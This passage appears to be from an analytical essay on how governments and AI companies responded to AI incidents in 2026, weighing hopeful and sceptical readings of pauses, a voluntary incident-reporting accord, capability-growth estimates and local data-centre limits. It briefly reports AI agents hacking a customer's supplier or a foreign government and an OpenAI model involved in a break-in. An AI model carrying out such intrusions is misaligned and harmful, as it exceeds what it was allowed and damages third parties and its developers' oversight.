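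Disputes over jurisdiction, a familiar cause of delay, have also reappeared. The likely new Speaker hasn't ruled out a special House panel on AI, but some incoming committee leaders have lobbied against one to protect their own jurisdictions. In AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), an advocate of mandatory audits warns that oversight is becoming harder as models become more powerful. A long dispute may therefore make the committees' job more difficult.

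### Whether the response was fast enough

One can read these months as good news for people who expect a takeoff of a few years. OpenAI shut down the model responsible within two weeks of the break-in, and outside researchers published a report within seven. Within eleven weeks, the two largest AI powers had agreed to tell each other about serious incidents. The companies and governments of 2026 learned quickly compared with Britain, which took 31 years to appoint effective factory inspectors, and with the EU, which has postponed parts of its AI Act. A three-year takeoff would leave time for many more rounds of accident and repair, as long as no early accident was catastrophic.

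On a less hopeful reading, most of this action was voluntary, and the people who took it could reverse it. OpenAI decided for itself when its models were safe to train again. Anthropic had already withdrawn a promise. The accord has no penalties, and the agreement on military AI is unwritten.

The hopeful reading is more convincing about repairs. A company whose agents have just hacked a customer's supplier or a foreign government has strong reasons to fix the fault and needs nobody's permission to do so. If a pause ends because the company has fixed the problem, it matters little that the pause was reversible. Collingridge would probably have approved of measures that are quick to adopt and quick to correct.

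The sceptical reading fits the evidence on pace better. A company that slows down loses its position unless rivals slow down too, and nobody has yet agreed to that. METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and the estimate covers October, after the pauses and Amodei's essay. Some research might have gone faster still without the pauses, but the public evidence doesn't show a slowdown.

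In November, local voters passed more than 40 ballot measures to restrict data centres, which are some of the few binding limits on AI development. Many voters may have been thinking about electricity bills and water, and developers can build elsewhere. But if a takeoff depends on a growing supply of chips, these measures could slow it more than a company pledge, because a company can't cancel them when a competitor pulls ahead.
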